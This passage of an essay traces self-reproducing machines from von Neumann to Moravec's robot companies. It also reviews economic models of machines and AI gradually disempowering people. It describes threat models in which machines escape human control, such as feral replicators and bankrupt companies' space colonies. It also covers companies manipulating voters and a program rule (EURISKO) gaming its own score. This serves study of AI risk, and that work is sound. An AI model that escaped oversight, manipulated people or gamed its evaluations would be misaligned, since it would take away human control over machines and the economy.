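Marshall and Eliot assumed that a machine could copy itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, credits the first theory of how this could work almost entirely to the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. He developed the theory in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

To build a copy of itself, a machine seems to need a complete description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this apparent paradox by having the machine use the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to copy.

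His design has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and finally puts the new description into the new machine. If *D* stands for these three devices together and φ(*D*) for the description of them, the process is

*D* + φ(*D*) → *D* + φ(*D*),

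with the parent on the left and its offspring on the right. The description never has to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it just as a photocopier duplicates a page in any language.

Von Neumann's informal version of a self-reproducing machine was a physical machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how it works. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one its instruction tape specifies, and throws it back if it is not. It joins the correct parts together until it has built a duplicate body, then copies its tape onto the duplicate's blank one and switches the duplicate on. Von Neumann later worked out a mathematical version on a grid of squares. Each square can be in any of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. This let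 him prove that a machine on the grid could reproduce itself.

Keeping the description separate from the body also makes evolution possible. Suppose the machine carries an extra device *F*, such as a gripper, so that its description is φ(*D* + *F*). Damage to the parent's gripper does not affect its offspring, because the constructor works from the description, not the parent's body. But an error in the description of *F* gives the offspring an altered gripper, and later generations inherit it because the copier duplicates the description, error included. An error in the description of *D* would usually produce a machine that cannot reproduce.

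Copying errors therefore supply variation and heredity. If an altered gripper also makes the machine quicker or slower at building copies, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. The changes need not make the machine worse. Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine that its description specifies from the available kinds of parts, including one more complex than its parent. *Babbage Meets Darwin* contrasts this with an 1891 argument by the American author Wilford Hall that no inventor expects a machine to evolve others more complex than itself. It is harder to say whether a line of machines would become more efficient or more capable over time, and Freitas and Gilbreath write that von Neumann largely did not address this question.

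Von Neumann's machine would be under Darwinian selection by the three tests, because it starts each copy on its own, its parts are free, and no one's preferences decide which copies remain. But he was studying the logic of reproduction, not predicting humanity's fate.

### Moore's artificial plants

The mathematician Edward Moore thought nobody was likely to build von Neumann's machine, because it had no practical use. In the *Scientific American* article *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) proposed a self-reproducing machine that would make money. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) calls this the first known suggestion for a real-world application of such machines.

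Moore's first model would stand on the seashore and run on sunlight. It would extract materials from air, seawater and sand, make them into wires, gears and screws, and assemble these into a copy of itself. Its owners would harvest it for its materials, as farmers harvest cotton. If it were built mainly of magnesium, for example, they would harvest it for the magnesium.

Moore admitted that a normal automatic factory would be much simpler to design, but it would produce at a constant rate, while his plants would multiply. If their number doubled every year, one plant would become more than a billion in 30 years. He proposed choosing between designs mainly by their doubling time. A population that doubled in six months or a year would be very successful, but one that took as long to double as money does at compound interest would be a poor investment. Plants that extracted gold from the sea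 would soon make gold so common that it was worth very little, so he preferred fresh water as a crop.

The three tests have mixed results for Moore's plants. The plants make their own copies and gather their own resources, like Marshall's machines, but people choose which designs to release and which plants to harvest, so the process is closest to breeding. If customers lost interest, a factory making ordinary goods would stop, but Moore's plants would go on multiplying until somebody stopped them. Moore realised that they would soon fill the oceans and continents if left alone, and he called for international controls on where people could grow them. He also expected ecologists to worry about competition with natural plants for sunlight.

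Moore wanted every generation to be an exact copy, at least at first, in case the plants took on "undesirable characteristics". Such a change could let them escape human control. For harvesting, he suggested giving the plants wheels or propellers and a built-in tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them. Suppose the owners keep a population of one million, letting it double each year and then harvesting half, and a copying error produces one plant whose descendants never migrate. Nobody harvests them, so they double every year. Moore's diagram of the growth gives one plant 1,048,575 descendants after 20 generations, so after 20 years the escaped plants would outnumber those under human control, provided there was room for both.

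The escaped line would be feral, and the harvest would have favoured it, because the owners removed only the plants that migrated. Exact copying would prevent this, since a plant with a broken propeller might still miss the harvest, but its offspring would have working propellers and migrate as designed.

In the same year, Iben Browning proposed fields of study for self-reproducing robots, such as "robot culturing" and "machine husbandry". The names suggest that he too expected people to manage the robots like crops or livestock. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his report mentions only three earlier discussions, by Čapek, von Neumann and Moore. Čapek is an odd choice, since his robots cannot reproduce and nearly die out as a result.

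### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon, where human construction workers would be expensive and in danger. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 100-ton "seed" that would mine and process lunar soil, then use it to make useful products and more factories.

The designers assumed that a seed could produce its own mass in a year. If each factory built only its own copy, the number would double every year after the first, which the seed would spend setting up. There would be 512 factories after ten years, with a combined output of 51,200 tons a year. Growth would be faster if all the factories worked together on each new one. With *N* factories, the next would take only 1/*N* of a year, so the time needed to reach *N* factories would be

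*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years.

On this assumption, output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and about 4 billion tons a year after 18, which the designers compared to the entire industrial output of humanity. These figures assume that the factories make only more factories and never wait for parts or materials. The designers called their estimates for the factory's components crude.

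Growth on this scale can still be under market selection. The designers suggested that the factory should expand until its capacity matched demand, then switch to making products until demand rose again. Machines would do all the physical work of reproduction, but human demand would determine how much they reproduced. People would also supply the variation, since engineers on Earth could control and reprogram the factory remotely and improve later versions to suit changing human needs. The designers listed "evolution" among the things such a system might do, but they meant a machine becoming more complex as it added or changed parts, which requires neither offspring nor competition.

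A factory that could not make all its own parts would give people another means of control. Engineers call a system's ability to make everything it needs *closure*. The designers found that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials from lunar soil fairly easily, but that obtaining the last few per cent could mean processing between ten and ten thousand times as much soil. They concluded that it might be cheaper to send the remaining 5–10%, which they called "vitamins", from Earth. Their reason was cost, but relying on these supplies would also limit reproduction, because factories that needed a shipment for every copy could not multiply faster than people sent shipments.

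People would then have to rely more on remote control, which works only while the machines respond to commands. If a copying error disabled a factory's receiver and the factory passed the error on, its descendants would be as hard to manage as Moore's plants that never migrated. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben, who have been developing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, ask whether designers should keep such machines under control by preventing them from evolving.

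Preventing evolution would not be enough to prevent runaway growth, since Moore's plants would reach a billion while remaining identical. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports on a later study in which Ellery considers limits on growth inspired by biology. One could imagine, for instance, a counter that stopped every line of machines after a fixed number of generations. But the counter would be part of the description each machine copied. If a copying error removed it from one line, that line would keep reproducing after the others had stopped.

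## Which selector did Hans Moravec rely on?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, relied on both selectors when he predicted, in books and articles from the 1980s and 1990s, that robots would succeed humanity. The NASA group designed its lunar factory to work for people on Earth, but Moravec considered what would happen to machines in space if the company that had sent them there went bankrupt. In his account, robots are under market selection while they work for customers on Earth, and come under Darwinian selection if they lose those customers in space.

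### *Mind Children*

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that people depend on two kinds of inheritance, their genes and their culture. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes culture as heredity that passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Culture changes much faster than genes, but so far it cannot continue without living people. Robots that could build, maintain and improve themselves would remove that dependence. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", having lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor.

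This argument is compatible with either selector. Culture could pass to machines because people kept buying better ones, or because the machines multiplied on their own. Moravec expected machines to handle their own reproduction, but even then they might reproduce only to fill customers' orders.

Moravec's language also mixes market and Darwinian selection. He wrote of "the invisible hand of Darwinian evolution", which applies Adam Smith's image of the market to Darwin's theory. He added that this hand is blind to the future and that people can now give it a little foresight. If people chose a goal and steered the evolution of machines towards it, they would be breeding the machines.

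### Robots for sale

Moravec set out the economics more clearly in a later article, *The Age of Robots* (1993). He forecast four generations of "universal" robots, which would switch jobs by switching programs, as personal computers do. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". The second would learn from its successes and failures, and the third would rehearse tasks in simulation before trying them. By 2040 the fourth would reason at least as well as people.

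Moravec expected sales to fund this progress. The best robots of 1993 cost as much as a house and had only a few profitable uses, such as spray-painting cars, but those uses encouraged further research. He thought more versatile robots would sell in larger numbers, which would lower the price until households could afford them.

Moravec regarded the adoption of robots as a matter of free choice. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt asked him about people who did not want this kind of progress. Moravec replied that people would either buy a housecleaning robot or not, and would later choose whether to upgrade to one that learns. He expected them to say yes each time. Yet he also said that progress is inflicted on people just as natural evolution is, and that people like him were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Both claims can be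 true, since each of Butler's mill owners was free to refuse an engine but could not stop the other from buying one.

Moravec predicted that by about 2050 companies would run without any human staff. They would sell household robots styled and programmed to please customers, and use very different robots for mining, manufacturing and research. Customers would never choose these worker robots, so Moravec expected the physical world, rather than "human whim", to shape them until they were more diverse than all existing life. But customers would still affect them indirectly, because the robots stay in use as long as their company does, and "only companies able to devise services of interest to the customers" would earn enough to survive.

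In these companies machines would decide how many robots to build, so the first test already points away from market selection. The other two tests still point towards it, because the money comes from human customers and their preferences determine which companies last. A company that built robots nobody paid for would soon be unable to build more.

### The circular-flow problem

Customers need incomes, however, and the robots would have taken their jobs. Moravec expected that nearly everyone would work to amuse other people while robots ran farming and manufacturing. But he argued that service providers can buy food today because farm and factory workers spend their wages on services. Once robots do that work, the money people pay for food and goods no longer comes back to them, because robots "will not engage in frivolous consumption". In what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, warehouses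 would fill with essential goods that nobody could afford.

Economists call the movement of money between companies and households the circular flow of income. Suppose households spend 100 on companies' products, and companies return all of it to them as wages and dividends. Households can then spend 100 again. If, because of automation, companies return only 90 of every 100, households can spend 90 in the second round, 81 in the third and about 35 in the eleventh.

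Moravec expected prices to fall too, because production would cost less and customers would have less money. If prices in the example also fell by 10% a round, people could go on buying as much as before. But low prices don't help someone with no income. The warehouses also wouldn't keep filling for long, because companies eventually stop making goods they can't sell. The companies as a group therefore need customers with money, but no single company gains by giving people money they may spend elsewhere.

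People would still receive some money through share ownership. A company can replace its workers with something more efficient, but its shareholders keep receiving dividends until they sell. If only a few people owned shares, society would resemble feudalism, with robots in place of serfs and capital in place of land. Everyone else would make a living by serving the owners. Moravec thought that a majority with free time, good communications and the vote would not tolerate this.

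Moravec considered two ways to spread the income. James Albus, an engineer and head of the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec also proposed extending the American social security system. Taxes on robot companies would subsidise pensions, and the government would gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth. In the example, taxing the missing 10 and paying it out as pensions would keep spending at 100.

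Moravec described himself as having free-market reflexes, but in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* he said he saw no alternative to redistribution, because strong incentives to work were pointless when even the best people could not compete with the machines. The pensions would also keep people involved in selection, because only people with money to spend can reward one company over another.

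### Laws built into the companies

Moravec wanted to control the companies by law as well as through their customers. Companies can already own property and sign contracts, but they have no right to life, and a court can fine or dissolve a company even if it has no people to imprison. Voters would set the taxes, which he expected to be a company's biggest expense. Robots would not get the vote, and he had few qualms about this because engineers could build them to enjoy serving.

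Moravec's main legal safeguard would shape the companies' motives. He imagined that the intelligence running a company would have a very powerful part that reasoned and planned, and a much simpler part that scored possible outcomes as good or bad. People would write the law into the scoring part, perhaps including all of company law, human rights and rules against monopoly. If dumping waste were illegal, for example, a company would find dumping it unattractive even if nobody could catch the company. Moravec thought such companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

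A company that would go bankrupt rather than break the law is at a disadvantage against one that would break it. Built-in laws therefore last only if every competitor has them or if breaking them isn't profitable. Moravec allowed for this with "police" clauses that would require law-abiding companies to act together against outlaws, by refusing to deal with them or by force. Other clauses would make companies that grew too large split into competitors. He expected some companies to find creative interpretations of the law, so people would need to tune the rules for a while to make them work as intended.

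Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created the machines and the laws controlling them, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

### Companies without customers

Moravec expected companies to move into space because competition for customers would require enormous research projects, and large, dangerous facilities would be heavily taxed on Earth. A company could land a small "seed" colony on an asteroid, where it would use local material and sunlight to grow to almost any size. The colony would send product designs to its parent company and receive market news in return. Like the NASA group's factory, the colony would still be under market selection.

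If the parent company then went bankrupt, its colony would have energy, raw materials and factories, but no customers, taxes or voters. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Bankruptcy ends a company on Earth that fails to please buyers, but it would free the company's machines in space. Normal market selection would therefore keep adding to the population of machines outside the market's control, and the taxes that supported people on Earth would contribute by driving more facilities off the planet.

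In Moravec's account, these feral colonies would share the solar system with former humans. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent robot would have to leave Earth and give up their vote, pension and police protection, in return for enough money to settle in space. He called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans.

The former humans would have no compulsory laws in their minds. The former companies would start with such laws, but Moravec expected them to matter less over time. Situations that the laws covered would rarely arise so far from people, and the machines would keep altering themselves with no voters to direct the changes.

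The third test gives a different answer in space, because human preferences no longer matter there. Each Ex gets its own energy and materials and decides for itself whether to grow, divide or found a colony. Moravec predicted that an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning that another Ex would take over its matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. Moravec (1992) predicted in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as empty territory ran out, success would increasingly depend on making better use of the matter and space already occupied.

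Moravec expected Exes to settle most conflicts through compromises, joint ventures or mergers, and to trade inventions and skills. He told Platt that fighting wastes energy and that a third party can eat the pieces. But an Ex that nobody wanted to deal with could still get what it needed from rock and sunlight, for as long as it could avoid being eaten. The Exes would therefore be under Darwinian selection.

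### Why redesign would not end selection

Moravec expected Exes to change by rebuilding themselves more than by having offspring. Animals evolve in small steps, so no species could suddenly acquire iron bones. Engineers can change the material and keep the design. Radios kept the same circuit when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and bridges kept the arch when iron replaced stone. An Ex could make changes that large to its own body without building a descendant.

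Moravec nevertheless wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because even a superintelligence would foresee the future only dimly. An Ex could not fully predict others more complex than itself, and testing a prototype would reveal only short-term problems. Exes that made big mistakes, or too many small ones, would perish. A few would choose well by luck and found later generations. Alchian had made a similar argument about firms.

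Selection can work in this way even without offspring. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 cautious Exes and 1,000 reckless ones, and each century 1% of the remaining cautious Exes and 5% of the remaining reckless ones perish. After fifty centuries, about 605 cautious and 77 reckless Exes remain, so the cautious share has risen from 50% to 89%. Survivors that then divide or found colonies can fill the places of those that perished.

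Selection can have a lasting effect, however, only if caution persists, and an Ex that redesigned its whole character every year might not stay cautious. Moravec suggested that Exes would protect themselves by dividing their minds into a detailed design that they changed often and a "constitution" of basic principles that they rarely changed. Occasionally an Ex might alter its constitution slightly or adopt part of another's. Exes with more effective constitutions would slowly become more common, so the constitutions would provide the heredity that Lewontin's third condition requires. Moravec called these constitutions both the DNA and the moral code of the world after biology.

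### Why he expected decency to last

Moravec thought the Exes' constitutions would preserve much of human morality, for two reasons. The first is that some basic habits have consequences too subtle to predict, so it is safer to keep those that have worked for a long time. He expected former companies to retain much of company law and former humans to remain decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?"

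The second reason is reputation. Moravec thought that a person can maintain relationships with about two hundred others, while an Ex could remember its dealings with billions. An Ex that cheated would find it harder to make deals for a very long time. Suppose each honest exchange earns 1, while a single fraud earns 100 but ends all later trade. Fraud is then more profitable only for an Ex that expects fewer than 100 further exchanges, and an immortal Ex could expect far more.

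This is a reasonable argument for honesty between trading partners of similar strength, but it applies much less to anyone with nothing to trade. An Ex could keep every promise to its equals and still absorb a weaker neighbour, if the others didn't mind. Moravec expected that people who stayed on Earth too long before becoming Exes might routinely be eaten. He compared them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds.

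### The marsupial comparison

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described people losing out to machines on Earth. The passage became well known after Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

Moravec began the passage with South America, where most mammals were once marsupials. When the isthmus of Panama joined the continent to North America, placental mammals came south. According to Moravec, their metabolism, reproduction and nervous systems were only slightly more effective, but they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He wrote that superior robots would affect people in the same way in a "completely free marketplace". Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would incidentally drive the price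 of these "beyond human reach". People who could not afford the necessities of life would die out.

The robots in this passage displace people by outbidding them for land, not by attacking them. Suppose people and robot industries each spend 100 a year on land, and each gets a share in proportion to its spending. At first each gets half. If the industries' spending then doubles five times to 3,200 while people's stays at 100, the price of land rises more than sixteenfold and people's share falls to 3%.

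This seems to contradict the 1993 article, in which Moravec expected the prices of food and manufactured goods to plummet. Both could happen in the same economy. Robots would make goods cheaper to produce, but they could not make more land on Earth, and they would want energy and materials for themselves. Food needs land and energy, so its price could rise or fall. The machines also spend differently in the two accounts. In the 1993 article, the robots spend nothing on frivolous consumption, so money doesn't return to people, while in the 1999 account the robot industries spend heavily on their own expansion. People lose out in both cases because the machines don't buy what people have to sell.

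The placental mammals were under Darwinian selection, since they produced their own young, found their own food and had no customers. The robot industries are harder to classify because they pay for everything they take. At the start, their customers include people, and an industry that serves people well can earn more and expand. As people run out of money, the industries increasingly sell to one another. A steelworks that supplies other robot industries is still under market selection in a literal sense, but its buyers are machines that use the steel to expand. As a whole, the industries are gathering resources to make more of themselves, regardless of who benefits. The passage therefore starts with market selection and ends with Darwinian selection, even though the industries buy and sell throughout.

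Joy missed this distinction. He read Moravec's passage as a warning about robots, but he named self-replication as the special danger of the new technologies, since a bomb explodes only once while one robot "can become many". The outcome Moravec described doesn't require runaway copying, because companies that built new factories in the ordinary way could also outbid people.

It also shows that the boundary between the two selectors in Moravec's work depends on incomes, laws and votes rather than on location itself. He expected market selection to hold on Earth because people there would have these protections, and Darwinian selection to prevail in space because the machines there would have left them behind. In a completely free market, people on Earth would have no protection either.

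### How much rests on the voters

Moravec did not expect a completely free market. In the same passage he wrote that people probably have some "breathing room" because governments collect taxes, which could support them in high style, perhaps for a long while. If the government in the example took a quarter of the 3,200 that the industries had for land and gave it to people to spend on land, people would have 900 and the industries 2,400, so people would get 27% of the land instead of 3%. A tax at this rate would keep people's share above a quarter however much the industries grew, because people's spending would grow too.

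The tax would last only as long as people could make the industries pay it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that keeping fully automated companies cooperating was essential. According to Joy, Moravec says in *Robot* that our main job in the 21st century will be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot ..." by passing laws that require them to be nice.

Almost every safeguard depends on the voters. They set the taxes that fund the pensions, and people use the pensions to buy from companies, which determines which companies survive. Voters also decide what the built-in laws require and whether robots can vote. Ownership depends on politics too, because shareholders receive dividends only while the law enforces their claims. In The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, people own the companies "only nominally". If the voters lost control, people could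 lose their incomes, and with them the market selection that gives companies a reason to serve them.

Moravec described two ways the companies might weaken the voters, although he didn't treat either as a serious threat. To win customers, companies would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He discussed this as a sales method, but a company that can steer customers can also steer voters, and taxes would be its largest expense. Under market selection alone, companies that persuaded people to vote for lower taxes would have an advantage over those that did not try. Only the built-in laws could rule this out, and they would have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

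Moravec expected people to scatter into small communities, which he called tribes, and to tax companies locally. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and lose its revenue, so he thought tribes would learn to keep their demands modest. But if each tribe undercut its neighbours, taxes could fall well below what the companies could afford. He told Blair that international regulation, through something like the United Nations or the World Bank, could prevent the worst dangers for countries that couldn't protect themselves. Such a body would presumably have to set a minimum tax as well.

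The built-in laws are Moravec's best answer to both problems. Voters who had to outwit a superintelligent company every year would probably lose eventually, but they would not need to outwit companies that had been given a lasting wish to obey the law. However, someone must keep revising the laws as the machines change. Moravec admitted that robots would be a moving target, though he thought the means of control would grow more powerful too. If people came to rely on machines to write the revisions, their control would depend on having already got those machines' motives right.

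None of this would protect people from the Exes. Moravec predicted that the space frontier would develop faster than "Earth's tame economy", and in 1993 he suggested that companies on Earth might extend their police clauses into a planetary defence. But two years later he told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes, and that humanity would not last long after that. He did not consider this a defeat, because he thought of robots as humanity's children and expected them to preserve people in simulation. Anyone who disagrees would have to rely on the planetary defence, in which companies that pay taxes and please customers would face rivals that do neither.

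## When does market selection stop favouring machines that serve people?

Anyone who expects the machines in space to defeat Moravec's planetary defence assumes that competition is strict enough that a firm with an avoidable cost will eventually fail. Economists have debated this assumption since Alchian compared profits to natural selection in 1950, and some concluded that competition is much less strict.

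### Does competition leave only efficient firms?

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's comparison in 1952. Levallois reconstructs her case in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* Penrose held that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and she thought that animals and firms did not, because firms grow when businessmen look for profits and natural selection does not involve motives. She also objected that people who describe the growth of firms as a law of nature make it seem inevitable and stop asking about ethics and public policy. She cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". Late in life Penrose grew more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

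Penrose's objections also apply to predictions that machines will outcompete humans because selection favours them. These predictions leave out the engineers, managers and legislators who could decide otherwise. But one firm's good intentions may achieve little against competitors who don't share them, as with Butler's mill owners. Penrose's point about policy is stronger, because a law binds all competing firms.

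In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that businesses that behave as the assumption predicts will prosper and acquire resources, while the others will lose them. Winter (1964) criticised this defence in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. According to Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers. Lewontin's third condition, heredity, suggests one of them. The firm that earns most this year has to behave in the same way next year, or its growth won't spread the policy that earned the profit. It also has to spend its earnings on expansion, because even the most profitable mill will stay small if its owner withdraws the profits.

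In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) went further and built a model in which the profit maximisers are the firms certain to fail. They define profit as the expected total of a firm's payouts, with later payouts counting for less. Earnings vary randomly around an average that the owner can influence. Earnings add to the firm's capital, payouts reduce it, and the firm goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero. Each extra pound of capital earns less than the one before.

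An owner who maximises profit will therefore reach a level of capital at which another pound is worth more to him paid out than kept in the firm. He takes nothing out until the firm reaches that level, then pays out everything above it. Because the reserves never grow past that level, a long enough run of losses can always wipe them out, and in unlimited time such a run is practically certain to come. If an owner instead steadily takes out less than the firm earns on average, the reserves grow and the firm has some chance of lasting for ever.

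As a made-up example, suppose each firm has a 10% chance of failing in its first decade. If the profit maximiser's risk stays at 10% a decade, it has a 35% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.5% chance of surviving five centuries. If the cautious firm's growing reserves halve its risk every decade, it has about an 81% chance of surviving for ever.

The cautious firm also has to find investors. If investors can get 8% elsewhere and the firm returns 12%, it can pay them 8% and use the rest as it likes. Dutta and Radner argue that this is the normal case, because firms differ in how productive they are. Profit maximisers eventually fail, while cautious firms can survive indefinitely, so as new firms keep arriving, nearly all the surviving firms end up being cautious.

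Dutta and Radner's result concerns the very long run and counts firms regardless of size. In models where firms can expand only out of their own earnings, profit maximisers tend to take over. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that competition will automatically eliminate a productive company that spends something on human supervision. It is less reassuring about who benefits, because the firms that last longest do so by keeping money their owners would otherwise have taken out, and in Moravec's account people without jobs live partly on dividends.

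### The part that consent plays

Markets may select for serving customers even if they don't reliably select for maximum profit. Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, examined why in their 1988 paper *Comparative Ecology*. They compared biological and market ecosystems to choose a model for software that evolves. In each, they looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rival can displace once most of a population follows them.

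Animals can take food by force, so the stable strategy in nature is what Miller and Drexler call "teeth and armor". Predators get better at catching prey, prey get better at escaping, and both put a lot of resources into the contest. Plants also waste resources on competition. A tree builds a huge column of wood mainly to get above its neighbours, whereas plants that cooperated would cover the ground like grass or moss and store their energy in a more useful form.

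In Miller and Drexler's idealised market, nobody can take anything without its owner's consent, so an entity that wants something has to offer something in return. One that gives its goods away steadily loses influence. Buyers who check what they are getting do better than careless ones and drive out fraudulent sellers. The stable strategy is to be "productive and wary". Producers in the same industry still harm each other, but they do so by competing to cooperate with everybody else. *Markets and Computation*, a companion paper, likewise credits suppressing force and protecting trademarks with spreading cooperation.

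Whoever enforces consent therefore helps determine which companies survive. Suppose a company can earn a unit of energy at a cost of 0.8, or steal it at a cost of 0.5 plus a fine of 2 if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, theft costs 0.7 on average, so it is cheaper than earning. With a 20% chance, theft costs 0.9, and the company does better by serving customers. Miller and Drexler hoped to make theft impossible in software by sealing off each program's data and currency so that no other program could reach them without permission. Courts and police cannot make theft impossible, and Miller and Drexler did not claim to have eliminated fraud or monopoly even in software.

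Miller and Drexler also proposed a "direct market", in which a successful program would own its earnings and could use them to buy more processing power and copy itself with small variations. Today, the money from a successful business technique goes to the people who use it, and the technique can't buy more space in human brains. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that a direct market resembles biology more than human markets do, and compare it to "social darwinism". The program would control when it was copied, but the money would still come from customers, and they expected those customers ultimately to be people.

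Miller and Drexler's discussion of EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, shows why the money must come from outside. EURISKO contained rules of thumb that created and judged other rules. A rule's score for "interestingness" determined how much computing time it got. One rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the other rules rated as interesting. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that the rules could not create and had to spend on computing time. A ring of rules that only rewarded one another would then run out of money, because the ring as a whole could gain money only from someone outside it who wanted its services.

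The same reasoning seems to rule out an economy in which machines serve only other machines, but only if somebody else owns the computers and charges for them. If a ring of such machines owned its computers and power station, it would have no outside bills and could carry on indefinitely without earning money from outsiders. Property rights protect people from theft by machines, but they give people influence over the machines only while people own something the machines need or have money the machines are trying to earn.

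### When people can no longer pay

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced on farms. Once tractors were cheap enough, a horse's work was worth less than its feed, so it could not keep its job by accepting less. The comparison leaves out that human workers are also customers. Horses never bought anything, so farms lost no customers by replacing them.

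Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, measure how much the present economy depends on people as consumers and as workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. They argue that if AI replaces human work, money will by default stop flowing to workers, as in Moravec's circular-flow problem, and people's preferences will have less effect on what companies make.

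Kulveit and colleagues also illustrate why rising wages would be poor evidence of safety. In a simplified model based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Higher productivity doesn't have to mean more goods, either. In *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, Barkan (2024) models an economy in which a new technology lets capital operate without workers, and finds that production can fall. In this model, one firm is the only seller and the only employer, so the result may not apply where companies compete.

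Korinek has worked out what happens to people when machines compete with them for resources as well as jobs. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes people and machines with the same equations. Each type *i*, whether human or machine, supplies labour and absorbs spending, which it uses to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply. Its numbers change according to

*N*ᵢ′ = *G*ᵢ*N*ᵢ,

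where *N*ᵢ is the population now, *N*ᵢ′ is the population in the next period, and *G*ᵢ is a growth factor, which plays the role of fitness. Output *Y* depends on human labour, machine labour and a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. People and machines between them absorb everything the economy produces, so

*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y*,

where *X*ₕ is total spending on people and *X*ₘ is total spending on machines. For a given output, whatever goes to machines is unavailable to people.

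Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, includes a version named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that food supply limits population. If *x* is spending per person, *s* is the amount a person needs to survive, and *n* is the rate at which a well-fed population grows, then the human growth factor is

*G*ₕ = min(1, *x*/*s*) × (1 + *n*).

Suppose *n* is 25% per generation. If people can afford only 80% of what they need, the growth factor is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the population stops growing. At 60%, the factor is 0.75, and after four generations the population is less than a third of its original size.

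In the model, machines can bring this about by becoming so productive that they acquire more and more of the fixed resource. Most people could fall below subsistence as a result, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article about Korinek's work. Korinek told the school that "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible". As with Moravec's robot industries, the machines in such an economy could be subject to Darwinian selection while paying for everything they took.

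The result depends on machines spending on their own behalf. In ordinary economics, an owner spends money on a machine because they expect to gain from it, and they would sell it or stop building more if they were going hungry. Korinek recognises this in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), which lists the question of ownership alongside the "Malthusian race" among its main topics. If people own the machines, they can live on the income, as Moravec expected shareholders to do.

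Ownership does not help tenants, who have to leave if machines bid up the rent, and it helps owners only while they can make companies pay them. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves. Suppose such systems start with 10% of all assets and reinvest everything, growing at 6% a year. People start with the other 90%, and their assets grow at 2% a year after they pay for what they consume. After 50 years, people still own 57% of all assets. After 100 years, they own only 16%, although they are more than seven times as rich as at the start.

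Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but no longer direct most of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet their basic needs. Which of the two occurs depends largely on prices. People who are seven times richer can buy plenty of entertainment if AI has made it cheap, but they can't afford enough land if its price has risen twentyfold.

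A tax could prevent both outcomes. In the example, taking a little under 4% of the AI systems' assets each year would slow their growth to 2% and keep the shares where they started, even if the government gave none of the money to people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing this. They argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

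Governments support millions of pensioners, which is some evidence against that argument. But pensioners vote in countries that also depend on working voters, many of whom expect to retire themselves. No modern state has had to decide how to treat its citizens when it needed almost none of them. People could probably bargain for a larger share of machine income while employers still need them than after their wages have collapsed.

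### When machines do the buying

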